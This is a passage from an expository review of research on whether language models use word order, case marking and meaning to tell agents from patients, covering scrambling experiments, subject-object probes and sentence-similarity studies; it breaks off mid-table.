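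Mahowald and colleagues argue that if case did all the work, the networks should have been almost perfect in the first group and at chance in the second. The second half of that argument is solid, since 82% is far above chance. The first half assumes that the networks could read the endings properly, which is doubtful. In a sample of 194 Russian clauses, the endings alone settled the roles in 86.6%. If people guess the rest as well as they guessed in the experiment, they should reach

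0.866 × 1 + 0.134 × 0.867 ≈ 0.98

The Russian network reached 92%. The 98% estimate is higher partly because it includes pronouns, but the network probably also missed case information that any Russian speaker would use.

### Does grammar matter in only 10 to 15% of clauses?

The 2022 preprint *Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses* concluded that grammar is indispensable in at most 10 to 15% of simple clauses. The reasoning is that people failed on 11% to 13% of clauses under unusually hard conditions, so their error rate should be an upper limit on how often grammar is needed. The published abstract has the vaguer phrase "a minority".

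The conditions were hard because participants saw no earlier sentences, adjectives or other parts of the clause, any of which might have helped. The main experiments also left out every clause with a pronoun as subject or object, which removed 85% of the English clauses. Most of these would have been easier, because English pronouns often show case. When the researchers put pronouns back, accuracy on those clauses was 92%, but it fell to 84% when they disguised the case by writing "I/me" or "he/him".

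But the error rate on a two-way choice can understate the share of clauses that need grammar, because people who guess are still right half the time. Suppose people knew the answer for some clauses and guessed at random on the rest. To score 89%, they would need to know only 78%, since 0.78 + 0.22 × 0.5 = 0.89. The share that needs grammar would then be 22%, twice the error rate. Inattention has the opposite effect, because it causes errors on clauses whose words are enough to show who acted. "10 to 15%" is best read as a rough figure for isolated clauses with two full nouns, and "at most" is too strong.

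Speakers may have to use a cue consistently even if listeners seldom need it. Mahowald and colleagues imagine a language that puts the subject first in 70% of clauses and the object first in 30%. A listener who hears "man bit dog" in that language will probably conclude that the dog did the biting, because a man biting a dog is odd enough to outweigh a 70:30 preference. Word order can override plausibility only if speakers stick to it even in sentences that would be clear without it. English word order is therefore an extremely reliable cue for a learner, human or machine, but most of the sentences they learn it from could be understood without it.

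### How often the patient comes first

Reinig and Markert cite Bader and Häussler's count of German active clauses with a subject and an accusative object. The object came first in 38 of 269 main clauses (14%) and 6 of 552 embedded clauses (1%). The main-clause figure fits Kempe and MacWhinney's finding that the first noun was the agent in 85% of German active sentences. A reader who ignored case and always took the first noun as the agent would therefore get roughly one main clause in seven wrong, and hardly any embedded ones.

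In Turkish, which marks case and normally puts the verb last, how often grammar is needed to tell who acted depends heavily on the kind of text. In *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca*, Altinok (2025) ran an automatic parser over a collection of Turkish language-understanding tests. Among clauses that expressed both subject and object, only 3.07% had one of the four orders that Altinok treats as non-canonical (object-subject-verb, object-verb-subject and the two that begin with the verb), compared with 1.1% in the comparable English tests. In conversation, the same four orders made up about 27% of 500 spontaneous utterances, and the object preceded the subject in about 21%, according to a 1982 count by Slobin and Bever that Türk, Atmaca and colleagues (2020) quote in *Resources for Turkish Dependency Parsing*.

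Altinok's tests are mostly native Turkish text, so translation can't explain much of this difference. Written Turkish probably reorders words less than speech does, and automatic parsing errors may also contribute. It may also matter that a language model wrote many of the test sentences, including the statements that a system must compare with a given text. If models tend to use the standard order, these sentences will contain fewer of the other orders.

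Clauses with both a subject and an object are also a minority in Turkish, because speakers leave out whatever the context makes clear. Altinok's parser found no subject in 74% of clauses with a finite verb. In *The Agent Preference in Ontogeny*, Huber, Küntay and colleagues (2026) found that the most common pattern in what Turkish adults say to small children was a patient followed by a verb, with no agent. The agent came first in only 43% of all utterances, but in 87% of those that mentioned one. Even in English, 22% of utterances to children began with the patient, mainly because of questions such as "What are you doing?"

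| Text | Clauses counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| German | Main clauses, object before subject | 14% |
| German | Embedded clauses, object before subject | 1% |
| German translated from English | Short main clauses, object before subject | 1.8% |
| Turkish tests | Subject and object both present, non-canonical order | 3.1% |
| Turkish conversation | Same four orders | about 27% |
| English tests | Subject and object both present, non-canonical order | 1.1% |
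| English speech to children | All utterances with a two-participant verb, patient first | 22% |

*How often text departs from the usual order. The rows count different things, so they are only roughly comparable.*

Counts of subjects and objects also miss ordinary passives, which have no object, so "The man was bitten by the dog" doesn't count toward the 1.1% for English.

### How translation hides a cue

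The 1.8% in the table comes from a training set, machine-translated from English into German, for teaching models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. While preparing their own German inference test, Reinig and Markert extracted 38,090 short active main clauses with a subject and an accusative object from this set. Only 698 put the object first. At the 14% rate, about 5,300 would have.

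Machine translation can produce this gap even if every translated sentence is good German. English puts the subject first, and that order is also correct in German, so the program can keep it, which leaves the collection as a whole with the word order habits of English. Translation may not be the whole cause, because people writing short test sentences also have little reason to emphasise the object by putting it first.

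The few object-first clauses that remain give a model little evidence about case. The great majority begin with "das" ("this" or "that"), as in "Das werde ich tun" ("This I will do"). "Das" has the same form in the nominative and the accusative, and "this" is unlikely to be the doer. A model could get such clauses right from meaning alone, without learning that "den" at the start of a sentence marks the patient.

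In such data, the rule "the first noun is the agent" works 98% of the time, so training does little to correct a model that relies on it. A test set from the same source hides the problem, because a model that ignores case loses few points on it. The model may still have learned about case from pretraining on native German text, but training on the translated data doesn't strengthen that knowledge, and testing on it doesn't show whether the model uses it.

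### What an average score can hide

Suppose that meaning gives away the agent in 88% of clauses, and that a model with no grasp of grammar gets 99% of these right and guesses on the others. Its average score is

0.88 × 0.99 + 0.12 × 0.50 ≈ 0.93

In 1,000 clauses, the model without grammar makes about 69 errors, and 60 of them are in the 120 clauses that need grammar. A model that was 99% right on everything would score only six points more. If 78% of clauses are guessable, which is the lower estimate, the model without grammar would still score 88%. A larger random sample of text doesn't help, because it contains the same proportion of hard clauses and only measures the model's 93% score more precisely.

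The assumption of near-perfect accuracy on one kind of sentence and chance on the other is realistic. In *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024) trained a model on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences to restore scrambled sentences to their original order. They then tested it on two types of simple sentence, 1,000 of each. The model restored 94.8% of the sentences in which animacy or agreement revealed the subject, such as "Sam throws the rock", but only 50.6% of reversible sentences, such as "Sam beats John". No model could do better than chance on the reversible sentences, since the scrambled words don't show who acted. Chen and colleagues argue that some models seem indifferent to word order because cues such as animacy and agreement can make it redundant.

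A model that relies on plausibility will do worse than guessing on sentences about implausible events, because it will get nearly all of them wrong by picking the more plausible actor. To distinguish this model from one that is 93% right on every kind of sentence, a tester has to report results on reversible and implausible sentences separately, and include enough of each to measure accuracy.

The proportions also change with the subject matter. Only 8% of the English clauses that Mahowald and colleagues examined had two animate nouns, but those clauses came from general web text. Witness statements and complaints to employers are largely about people acting on people. Some of these events are still easy to guess, since judges sentence defendants and not the reverse. But either of two colleagues could have threatened, misled or reported the other. If 60% of the clauses in a document were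 like that, the model that scored 93% on general text would score 0.40 × 0.99 + 0.60 × 0.50, or about 70%.

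## Scrambled-word tests: what models lose when order is destroyed

Scrambling a sentence's words should ruin a model's answers if it finds the agent from word order, but make little difference if it guesses the agent from the words' meanings. Researchers have tested many models this way since about 2020, and the results look contradictory, because some models kept most of their accuracy and others lost nearly all of it.

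"Scrambling" covers different experiments. Researchers can train a model on normal text and scramble only the test sentences, or they can scramble the training text to find out how much a model learns without normal word order. Case-marking languages also allow grammatical reorderings, which move whole phrases without changing the meaning, as in the German "Den Kunden warnt der Arzt" ("The doctor warns the customer"). Only a grammatical reordering guarantees that the question of who did what to whom still has a right answer.

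### Scrambling the test sentence

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, tested BERT and two of its descendants, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They trained each model on tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English comprehension tests, and kept examples it got right, with equal numbers of both answers. Then they shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. On five of the six two-answer tasks, 75% to 90% of the answers stayed correct. On the sixth, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to 51%, about the same as guessing. One of the five tasks asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. A model that had correctly matched "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" with another question still matched it after it was shuffled to "marijuana can cancer How you smoking give lung?"

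The range of 75% to 90% sounds more impressive than it is, because guessing would keep half of the answers correct. Pham and colleagues therefore also calculated how much of each model's advantage over guessing disappeared:

sensitivity = (100 − accuracy after shuffling) / (100 − 50)

On this scale, the five tasks range from 0.21 to 0.49, so shuffling removed between a fifth and a half of the models' advantage and left the rest intact.

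A second version of the experiment comes closer to testing role assignment. The researchers swapped two random nouns in a sentence, which often changes its meaning but leaves it more or less grammatical. On a task about whether two news sentences are paraphrases, 96.5% of the answers stayed the same. Half of the examples were true paraphrases, so even if every changed answer came from that half, the models still accepted 93% of the true paraphrases after the swap. Some swaps preserve the meaning, but surely not that many do. These models were mostly matching words between the two sentences, and the researchers found attention heads that did this.

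Koustuv Sinha and others reported similar results in inference tasks, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. According to *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (Sinha, Jia and colleagues, 2021), that earlier study found that both transformers and older kinds of network had high accuracy on scrambled examples in English and Chinese. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the premise describes a soccer game with several males playing, and the conclusion is that some men are playing a sport. Models still get it right when both sentences are scrambled. Nobody in this example acts on anybody else, so a model can succeed without tracking who did what to whom.

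### Training on scrambled text

Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa models from scratch on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia, after shuffling the words in each sentence so that none kept its original position. They then briefly trained these models on each task with normal sentences. The model trained on shuffled text scored only 3.3 percentage points lower on average than one trained on normal text. A model trained on words drawn at random according to their frequency scored 18 points lower. They concluded that most of the benefit of pretraining comes from learning which words occur together.

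The result held even on PAWS, a paraphrase test built with word swaps so that models would need word order. The shuffled model scored 89.7% and the normal one 94.5%. But the brief task training used normal sentences, so the shuffled model could have learned about order then. When the researchers shuffled the task training too, accuracy dropped noticeably on PAWS and most of the other tasks.

The shuffled model also did badly at subject-verb agreement, one of the cues to who acted. One test used sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are", and a model passed if it gave "are" a higher probability than "is". The normal model was right 91% of the time and the shuffled model 59%, where guessing gives 50%. On a second agreement test, the normal model scored 88% and the shuffled model 71%. A third test showed no gap, but even the normal model scored only 69% on it. The models had no extra training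 on normal text before these tests, so the results are probably a better guide to what the shuffled model had learned.

The experiment also tested a model trained on normal sentences without position embeddings, the vectors that give a transformer its information about order by marking each token's place in the text. This model did far worse than the one trained on shuffled text, scoring 57% on PAWS. The result is puzzling because position embeddings should be useless to a model trained on shuffled text if that text contains no information about order.

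*Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) explains why. The words were shuffled before the software split them into tokens, so the pieces of a long word stayed together in the right order. The model could learn from them that neighbouring positions belong together. Shuffling a short sentence also leaves some neighbouring words together by chance. Sentence length provides some information too, because some words are common in short sentences ("thank" in "thank you") and others in long ones.

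To test whether the shuffled model encoded word order, Ravishankar and colleagues trained a probe to predict which of two words came first in a normal sentence, using the model's vectors for those words. With 10,000 training examples, the probe was right 72% of the time, compared with 80% for the normal model and 50% for the one without position embeddings. So it is inaccurate to describe the shuffled model as "trained without word order".

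They also tried harder tasks. One uses sentences like "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", in which a reader can tell who "he" is only by knowing who explained the theory to whom. On WinoGrande, a set of such sentences, accuracy fell from 62.9% for the normal model to 55.7% for the shuffled one. Guessing gives 50%, so the shuffled model lost more than half of the normal model's advantage over guessing. On another set, the shuffled model and the model without position embeddings both scored about 63%, while the normal model scored 73.5%. These tasks come closer to role assignment than anything in GLUE, and training on normal word order clearly helped with them.

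### Larger models and other languages

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, asked whether larger models cope better with shuffled training text. They compared perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, between each shuffled version of English and normal English. Some of the shuffles are random, while others follow a fixed rule and can be undone by a reader who knows it.

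In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the extra perplexity from one fixed shuffle was 22% for the smallest model (half a billion weights) and 17% for the largest (14 billion). It barely changed in the sizes between, so the evidence for a trend comes mainly from the largest model. With random shuffling, the extra perplexity grew from 34% to 39%. A bigger model can learn the strange grammar a fixed shuffle creates, but it can't recover information that random shuffling removes. Jia and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "The sun revolves around the earth". If it came from a random shuffle, a reader can't tell whether the original had the earth revolving around the sun. World knowledge would settle that case, but it wouldn't help with "Sam beats John".

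*Anything Goes?* (2025) suggests that shuffling matters at least as much in languages with free word order as in others. Every kind of shuffle made a statistically significant difference to learning in Russian and Turkish, which have free word order, and in Dutch, while local shuffles had a weaker or non-significant effect in English, German and Chinese. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) also trains small GPT-2 models on shuffled text in nine languages, including Russian and German, and argues that models fail to separate possible human languages from impossible ones. Neither result concerns who did what to whom. Random shuffling also differs from natural reordering, because Russian speakers move phrases for a reason, usually emphasis.

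### Redundancy: when the words give the order away

Chen and colleagues, who attribute the early findings to redundant word order, measure redundancy with pointwise mutual information, the amount that a scrambled sentence tells a reader about the original:

pmi(s; t) = log₂ [ q(s | t) / p(s) ]

Here s is the original sentence and t is the scrambled one. A language model gives p(s), the probability of the original sentence without the scrambled words as input. The paper's model for restoring scrambled sentences gives q(s | t), the probability of the original sentence given the scrambled words.

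The researchers then scrambled sentences from seven comprehension tasks and recorded whether RoBERTa kept its correct answers. It tended to keep them when the mutual information was high, though the interval around the estimated effect (−0.09 to 3.67) just includes zero. The effect of scrambling also varied a lot between tasks. For example, it hardly affected judgements of whether a film review was positive but often changed the answers to yes-or-no questions about a passage.

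Scrambling the test examples also often changed the answers on COPA, a test about causes and effects. Ravishankar's group had found that training on shuffled text lowered the score on the same test by only two points. These results are compatible because Ravishankar's shuffled-text model had trained on scrambled text and then seen normal COPA examples, while a normal model first encounters scrambled text in the test itself. The normal model in Ravishankar's experiment also scored only 62% on COPA, so its score had little room to fall.

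Mutual information is a coarse measure for studying semantic roles. Suppose a sentence has a prior probability of one in 2³⁰, about one in a billion. If its scrambled words allow only one order, q is 1 and the mutual information is 30 bits. If they allow two equally likely orders, as with "Sam beats John" and "John beats Sam", q is 0.5 and the mutual information is 29 bits. Complete uncertainty about who did what to whom lowers the mutual information by only one bit, so the sentence can still count as highly redundant.

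*Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues, 2021) tested redundancy more directly. Its program takes a sentence's words in random order, cuts the sequence into pieces, rearranges them and keeps any change that raises the sentence's probability under GPT-2, until it finds no further improvement. The researchers then gave the restored sentences to a BERT model trained on normal text. On a large inference task, BERT scored 83.7% with the original order, 65.5% with random order and 79.4% with the restored order.

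These three results settle much of the early dispute. BERT did depend on word order, since its score fell 18 points when the words were in random order. But the program derived its order from the words alone, so the original order can have added only about four points beyond what the words already supplied. The task therefore hardly needed the original order, which fits the rough estimate from real text that grammar determines who acted in only 10 to 15% of isolated clauses.

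The restored sentences show that the remaining errors can come from swapping who did what. In one original sentence, Mao Zedong's philosophical essay furthered a thesis of Marx and Lenin. In the program's version, Marx and Lenin's essay furthers Mao's thesis. That sentence is fluent and grammatical, and its only error is the swapped roles, which make it historically impossible. Chen and colleagues had similar cases. Their restoring model turned a question about how India would be affected if Donald Trump became president of the US into one about how the US would be affected if the president of India became Donald Trump.

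### What newer generative models do with scrambled text

*Language Re-generation* (Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small GPT-2 models trained only on shuffled English could learn to restore normal sentences from 100,000 pairs of scrambled and original text. With fully shuffled input, the model restored 23% of short spoken sentences exactly, but only 1% of sentences from books, which averaged 47 words. In its output for the long sentences, grammatically linked words stood about as far apart as they do in real sentences (3.20 words on average, against 3.16), but mostly the wrong words were linked. The match between the grammatical links in the output and those in the original was only 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Normal-looking structure is therefore no evidence that a model has recovered the right agent.

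Exact matching can also be too strict, because the same words can often form several good sentences. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each with only one accepted order. That makes scoring easy, but a model could pass by remembering the expressions, and the test can't show whether the model would restore "Sam beats John" correctly.

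*Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023), which sometimes comes up in discussions of word order, tested GPT-4 on text with the letters scrambled inside every word, so that "Jon Rahm won" became "oJn amRh wno". GPT-4 undid about 95% of the scrambling. Because the words stayed in order, the result shows that GPT-4 could recognise badly misspelled words, but not how it would handle misplaced ones.

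*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) scrambled the words of short stories before asking models about a character's intentions. In one story, Henry switches off the TV and picks up a textbook just before his mother comes in. She asks what he has been doing, and he says "Reading". The models had to choose the reason for his answer. Even with the words scrambled, three of the stronger models of the time, including one from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, did reasonably well on most kinds of question, though not on metaphors.

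The test doesn't show that these models can read intentions without knowing who did what, because Hu and colleagues left the question and the answer options unscrambled, and the question names the speaker ("Why has Henry responded in such a way?"). Most of the other information needed to answer comes from the words "TV", "textbook" and "mother". The researchers didn't give the scrambled stories to people, who might also have guessed well. A test of whether a model keeps track of the participants would need stories that still make sense when the mother and son are exchanged.

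Measurements inside models suggest that scrambling a sentence changes how they represent it. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares pairs of models by whether they represent the same sentences as similar. The agreement score was 0.47 when both models received normal sentences and 0.44 when one received paraphrases. It fell to 0.22 when one received scrambled sentences, about the same as for lists of words (0.21). Scrambling made almost no difference in the first layer, but its effect grew through the middle layers, as one would expect if early layers mostly record which words are present and later ones combine them. These results rule out that large models represent sentences as unordered collections of words, but scrambling changes many things about a sentence besides who did what to whom.

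### Five languages and four disruptions

Most of this work used English, where word order is the main cue to roles. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (Feldman, Barak and Peng, 2026) compared English, Chinese, German, Spanish and Russian. If models use case endings, scrambling should hurt them less in Russian than in English.

They tested two multilingual relatives of BERT, called mBERT and XLM-R, each trained on about 100 languages. For every sentence they hid one content word and asked the model to fill it in, accepting only the exact word. After balancing, they had roughly 300 sentences per language. They disrupted the sentences in four ways:

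- **Full scrambling** moved all the words at random.
- **Content scrambling** moved only nouns, names, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and left words such as articles in place.
- **Head swaps** exchanged a word with one that depends on it grammatically, such as a verb with its object, and repeated this through the sentence.
- **Dictionary forms** replaced every word with its basic form, so that "analyzed" became "analyze". The order stayed the same, and the model had to supply the basic form of the hidden word.

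| Language | Normal | Full scrambling | Content scrambling | Head swaps | Dictionary forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.3% | 0.6% | 16.6% | 7.9% | 21.8% |
| Chinese | 32.5% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 11.0% | 33.3% |
| German | 33.8% | 1.3% | 19.5% | 16.8% | 15.0% |
| Spanish | 33.8% | 1.3% | 17.5% | 10.0% | 18.1% |
| Russian | 29.3% | 1.3% | 14.7% | 7.8% | 12.6% |

*How often XLM-R recovered the hidden word, from Feldman and colleagues.*

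Full scrambling reduced accuracy to almost nothing in every language, including Russian, where the other model, mBERT, fell from 27.6% to 0.8%. Even with five guesses, the models found the hidden word at most 6.7% of the time. Feldman and colleagues conclude that word order is the dominant cue for these models and that word endings don't make up for its loss. They also tested Turkish, but long Turkish words break into so many tokens that the models could hardly recover them even from normal sentences.

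Removing word endings also lowered accuracy, especially in Russian, where it cut XLM-R's accuracy by more than half. It made no real difference in Chinese, which has almost no endings to remove. These drops are hard to compare with those from scrambling, because replacing words with their dictionary forms changes the right answer as well as the context, and because it altered 56% of the Russian words but only 19% of the English ones.

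XLM-R seems to handle head swaps better in German, where it lost half its accuracy, than in English, where it lost about three-quarters. The researchers suggest that German endings and function words limit the loss. Some of the difference may simply reflect how many words the swaps moved, which was 34% in the German sentences and 46% in the English ones. Russian has more case marking than German, yet accuracy fell as much as in English, though the swaps moved 57% of the Russian words.

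### Why a lost word is not a lost agent

The Russian result doesn't prove that these models ignore case when they work out who did what, because the task is to guess a hidden word. In the researchers' English example, the model has to find "analyzed" in "the scientist ___ the books yesterday". A model could correctly treat the scientist as the agent and still guess "read". Even in normal sentences, XLM-R missed about two-thirds of the hidden words, and misassigned roles can't plausibly explain all of those errors.

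Scrambling also moves the gap. The example becomes "yesterday the the scientist books ___", where the neighbouring words no longer show what kind of word is missing. People might do badly on this too, so Feldman and colleagues recommend testing them on the same items. The researchers also point out that scrambled sentences are ungrammatical, so some of the loss may come from input unlike anything in the models' training.

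Scrambling a German sentence also separates articles from their nouns, and the articles carry most of the case marking. In "Der Arzt warnt den Anwalt" (the doctor warns the lawyer), neither noun changes its form between nominative and accusative.

| Change | Example | Who warns whom? |
|---|---|---|
| Full scrambling | den warnt Arzt der Anwalt | No way to tell, though "der Anwalt" hints at the lawyer |
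| Content scrambling | Der Anwalt warnt den Arzt | The lawyer warns the doctor |
| Grammatical reordering | Den Anwalt warnt der Arzt | The doctor warns the lawyer |

*Three changes to "Der Arzt warnt den Anwalt".*

Full scrambling destroys case information here as well as word order, although it was supposed to leave case intact. The same five words also make up "Der Anwalt warnt den Arzt", so no reader could recover the roles from them. Content scrambling can be worse, because it keeps the articles in place and moves the nouns, which can produce a grammatical German sentence with the opposite meaning. If a test asked for the agent and used the original sentence as its answer key, it would mark a model wrong for reading the new sentence correctly. Gentler scrambles, such as the local shuffling that Papadimitriou and colleagues used with their probes, separate fewer words but can still detach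 an article from its noun.

Russian is better suited to the purpose because its case endings are on the nouns themselves. "Vrach preduprezhdaet klienta" means that the doctor warns the client, and the final "-a" marks the client as the object, so even a full scramble of the sentence still shows who warns whom. Feldman's Russian data therefore contain sentences in which case still shows who acted, but the experiment did not test whether the models could identify the actor.

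Scrambling is a better test of tasks than of models. If accuracy stays high, the examples can be solved without the original order, so a good score on them is no evidence that a model assigns roles correctly. The same model may still use order whenever it matters, as BERT's 18-point loss under random order suggests. If accuracy falls sharply, the model relied on something the scrambling removed, which might be the order of agent and patient, the link between an adjective and its noun, or simply a familiar-looking sentence.

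To test role assignment with scrambled words, a researcher would have to keep each case marker with its noun, use reversible sentences, and ask who acted. The words of "Vrach preduprezhdaet klienta" ("The doctor warns the client") can then be arranged in six orders. Russian grammar allows all six, so the test becomes an ordinary comprehension test.

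## Inside the model: similarity measures and probes

Scrambling a sentence can show that a model's answer depends on word order, but researchers have to examine the model's activations to find out what it represents about the participants. Some train probes to tell subjects from objects. Others check whether the model's vectors are more similar for two sentences about the same event than for two sentences with the roles reversed. A probe may overstate what the model uses, and a similarity measure can miss information that a probe would easily extract.

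### Subjects and objects, layer by layer

Probes, like scrambling tests, can miss a model's use of word order when the words alone make it easy to guess which noun is the subject. Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore trained their subject-object probes on ordinary sentences but scored nouns with predictable roles separately from those with unpredictable roles.

The researchers trained the probes on 864 subjects and 864 objects from grammatically annotated English text, all from clauses with both a subject and an object. Besides the probes for each layer of BERT and GPT-2, they trained one on only the fixed vector that a word has before the model adds information about its position or context. They used this probe to sort the nouns. A noun was prototypical if the word alone suggested the right role, as "chef" does for the subject of "chopped", and non-prototypical if it suggested the wrong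 one, as "onion" would.

Probes identified the roles of prototypical nouns accurately at every layer. For non-prototypical nouns, the early layers mostly reflected the role the word suggested, and the correct role became readable gradually over the first half of the network. Most nouns in real text are prototypical, so the average accuracy was high at every layer and hid this change.

A probe might still identify a noun's role from the other words in the sentence, without using their order. To rule this out, the researchers swapped the subject and object of real clauses to make sentences like "The onion chopped the chef". The two versions contain the same words, but probes on the higher layers classified the nouns in both with high accuracy. BERT's vector for "onion" therefore depends on the word's position in the sentence, even when that position makes the event absurd.

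Finally, the researchers trained and tested probes on shuffled sentences in which no word had moved more than two places. The probes still did well on prototypical nouns but fell to about chance on the others. Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that knowing roughly which words come early is not enough to override word meaning. In short clauses, though, the shuffle can remove even this rough information about order. The nouns in "The onion chopped the chef" are three places apart, so moving each by two places can reverse them. Only nouns at least four places apart are certain to keep their order.

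These probes identify grammatical roles, and their training data did not require them to distinguish subjects from agents. Ordinary passives were excluded because they have no object, and in the remaining clauses the subject was usually the agent.

The GPT-2 results were similar to BERT's but need more careful interpretation. Unlike BERT, GPT-2 reads only from left to right, so its vector for "onion" is the same in "The onion chopped the chef" and "The onion was chopped by the chef". A probe that correctly labels such a noun as a subject must rely on something like the absence of an earlier verb, which is close to the first-noun heuristic.

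The probe design comes from a 2021 study of multilingual BERT by Papadimitriou and others, which included languages with ergative case. In Basque, for example, the subject of "The woman slept" has the same case as the object of "The man saw the woman", while the word for "man" takes the ergative case. The researchers trained probes on clauses with an object and tested them on the subjects of clauses without one. Probes trained on ergative languages were less likely to class these nouns with the other subjects, so the model's vectors reflected how each language groups its nouns. The probes' decisions also varied with animacy, case and passive voice, which suggests that being a subject was a matter of degree in this model and depended partly on meaning.

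### Which sentences lie close together?

To study semantic roles directly, Denning and colleagues wrote 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" and made four variants of each. They then measured how close each variant was to the original in four models: BERT, the smallest GPT-2, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and Persimmon with 8 billion.

To get one vector per sentence, they took the vector at the full stop, where a left-to-right model has read everything. For BERT they used a special token at the start. They rescaled each number in the vectors so that a few very large ones could not dominate, and then computed the cosine similarity of the two vectors, a and b:

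cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

| Variant of "The lawyer saved the author" | Roles | Closeness in all four models | Similarity according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author saved the lawyer | reversed | closest | low |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | same | second | high |
| The attorney rescued the writer | same | third | high |
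| The attorney was rescued by the writer | reversed | farthest | low |

*How Denning and colleagues' variants compare with the original sentence. Differences within "high" and within "low" were not statistically significant.*

In every model, reversing the roles changed the full stop's vector less than making the sentence passive did. The effect was strongest in BERT, where it should hold for at least 95% of such sentence sets, and weakest in Llama 2, where the estimate was 77% to 91%. Averaging the vectors of all the words gave similar results.

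People did the opposite. The researchers analysed ratings from 117 students, who judged pairs from 24 of the sets on a scale from 1 to 100. Each student saw only one pair of each type, mixed with unrelated pairs to make the study's purpose less obvious. They rated the passive about as similar to the original as the version with synonyms, and the role reversal no more similar than the variant that changed everything.

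Cosine similarity can't establish that people represent meaning and models only form. It reflects every number in the vectors, so a property that affects few of them has little influence, however clearly they encode it. Suppose each sentence has a vector of 100 numbers, all either +1 or −1, of which 4 depend on who acted and 20 on whether the sentence is active or passive. Reversing the roles flips 4 numbers and leaves 96 unchanged, which gives a similarity of (96 − 4) / 100 = 0.92. Making the sentence passive flips 20 and gives (80 − 20) / 100 = 0.60. The reversed sentence is therefore much closer to the original than the passive one is, although a probe could identify the agent perfectly from any one of the 4 numbers.

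Small wording changes that reverse a sentence's meaning often have little effect on similarity scores. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example from SONAR, a system that turns sentences into vectors. Two long sentences about grant funding that differ only in the words "very well" have a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98.

The comparison with people is also loose, because the students made a deliberate judgement about two sentences and the models did not. The students may well have taken "similar" to mean "similar in meaning". Denning and colleagues acknowledge the difference and don't compare the two sets of numbers directly. Their experiment does establish that roles influence these vectors as a whole less than grammatical form and shared words do.

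### Twelve ways to describe a gift

Roles might still be readable from a small part of the vector, so Denning and colleagues ran a second experiment to look for them there. With only actives and passives, a classifier could recognise an active and its passive without representing roles, by checking whether the two nouns had changed places and whether exactly one sentence contained "by".

To make such tricks harder, the researchers used 12 constructions built around verbs like "give", such as "The man gave the woman the milk", "The milk was given to the woman by the man" and "It was the woman who the man gave the milk to". Each construction appeared in two versions, one with the man giving and one with the woman giving. There were 50 such sets, or 1,200 sentences in total. Denning and colleagues call the receiver the "patient". Many linguists would say "recipient", but the test still depends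 on who did something to whom.

The researchers again started with cosine similarity. They grouped the sentence pairs by how many of three grammatical features differed: voice, the use of "to" for the receiver, and an opening like "It was the man who". When one feature differed, three of the models had slightly closer vectors for pairs with the same roles than for pairs with reversed roles, and BERT showed no reliable difference. When two or three differed, BERT, Llama 2 and Persimmon showed no reliable difference, and GPT-2 had closer vectors for pairs with reversed roles. People rated pairs with the same roles as more similar in every group.

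When none of the features differed, all four models had closer vectors for pairs with reversed roles than for pairs with the same roles. This may show only that vectors are closest for sentences of identical form, because the two kinds of pair are poorly matched. In each set, 12 of the 22 reversed-role pairs of this type have exactly the same construction in both sentences, like "The man gave the woman the milk" and "The woman gave the man the milk". The two sentences in each of the 10 same-role pairs differ in construction. For example, one might begin "It was the man who" and the other "It was the milk that".

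The main test used a classifier, and worked like this:

- Subtract one sentence's vector from the other's.
- Train a linear classifier to tell from the difference whether the two sentences have the same roles or reversed ones.
- Train it on 9,000 pairs from 10 of the 12 constructions, and test it on 200 pairs from the other two.
- Repeat this for all 66 ways of choosing the two test constructions.

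Guessing gives 50%, and most layers of most models scored below 60%. The best was layer 5 of GPT-2, which averaged somewhere between 59% and 67%. Its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which constructions the researchers held out, and in nearly 35% of the tests it was no better than chance. The same 50 sets of nouns appeared in training and testing, so unfamiliar words can't explain the low scores. What the classifier learned about givers in some constructions often failed to carry over to others.

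Attention heads gave a much clearer result. For each of BERT's 144 heads, the researchers took the ten weights that link the giver and receiver to each other, to the verb and to the thing given. They put the weights for two sentences side by side and trained the same kind of classifier on them. Several heads did well, and the best, in layer 11, reached 79% accuracy. That head was almost as accurate when the sentences differed in three features (78%) as when they differed in none (80%).

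The weights in this head also show a pattern that doesn't depend on the classifier. The verb and the thing given both put more weight on the agent than on the receiver, and the receiver put more weight on the agent than the agent did on the receiver. This held in most of the constructions, regardless of the agent's position. Denning and colleagues report in their 2024 conference paper that this head was right 83% of the time on the constructions their first group of participants had seen, while the other heads averaged 49.8%.

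The researchers looked only at BERT's heads, because in left-to-right models a word can't give weight to later words. They also note that the best head's accuracy exceeds a human figure of 70.3%, but that figure is the share of participants who rated pairs with the same roles as more similar. It was only 56.9% in the first group. None of the participants had to say who gave what to whom, so the comparison doesn't show that one attention head is better than people at this.

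### Could the classifier have found the roles?

The weak result for the full vectors depends on a method that can fail even when the roles are easy to read. Suppose one number in each vector is +1 when the man is the giver and −1 when the woman is. Subtracting gives four cases:

| Giver in first sentence | Giver in second sentence | Difference | Right answer |
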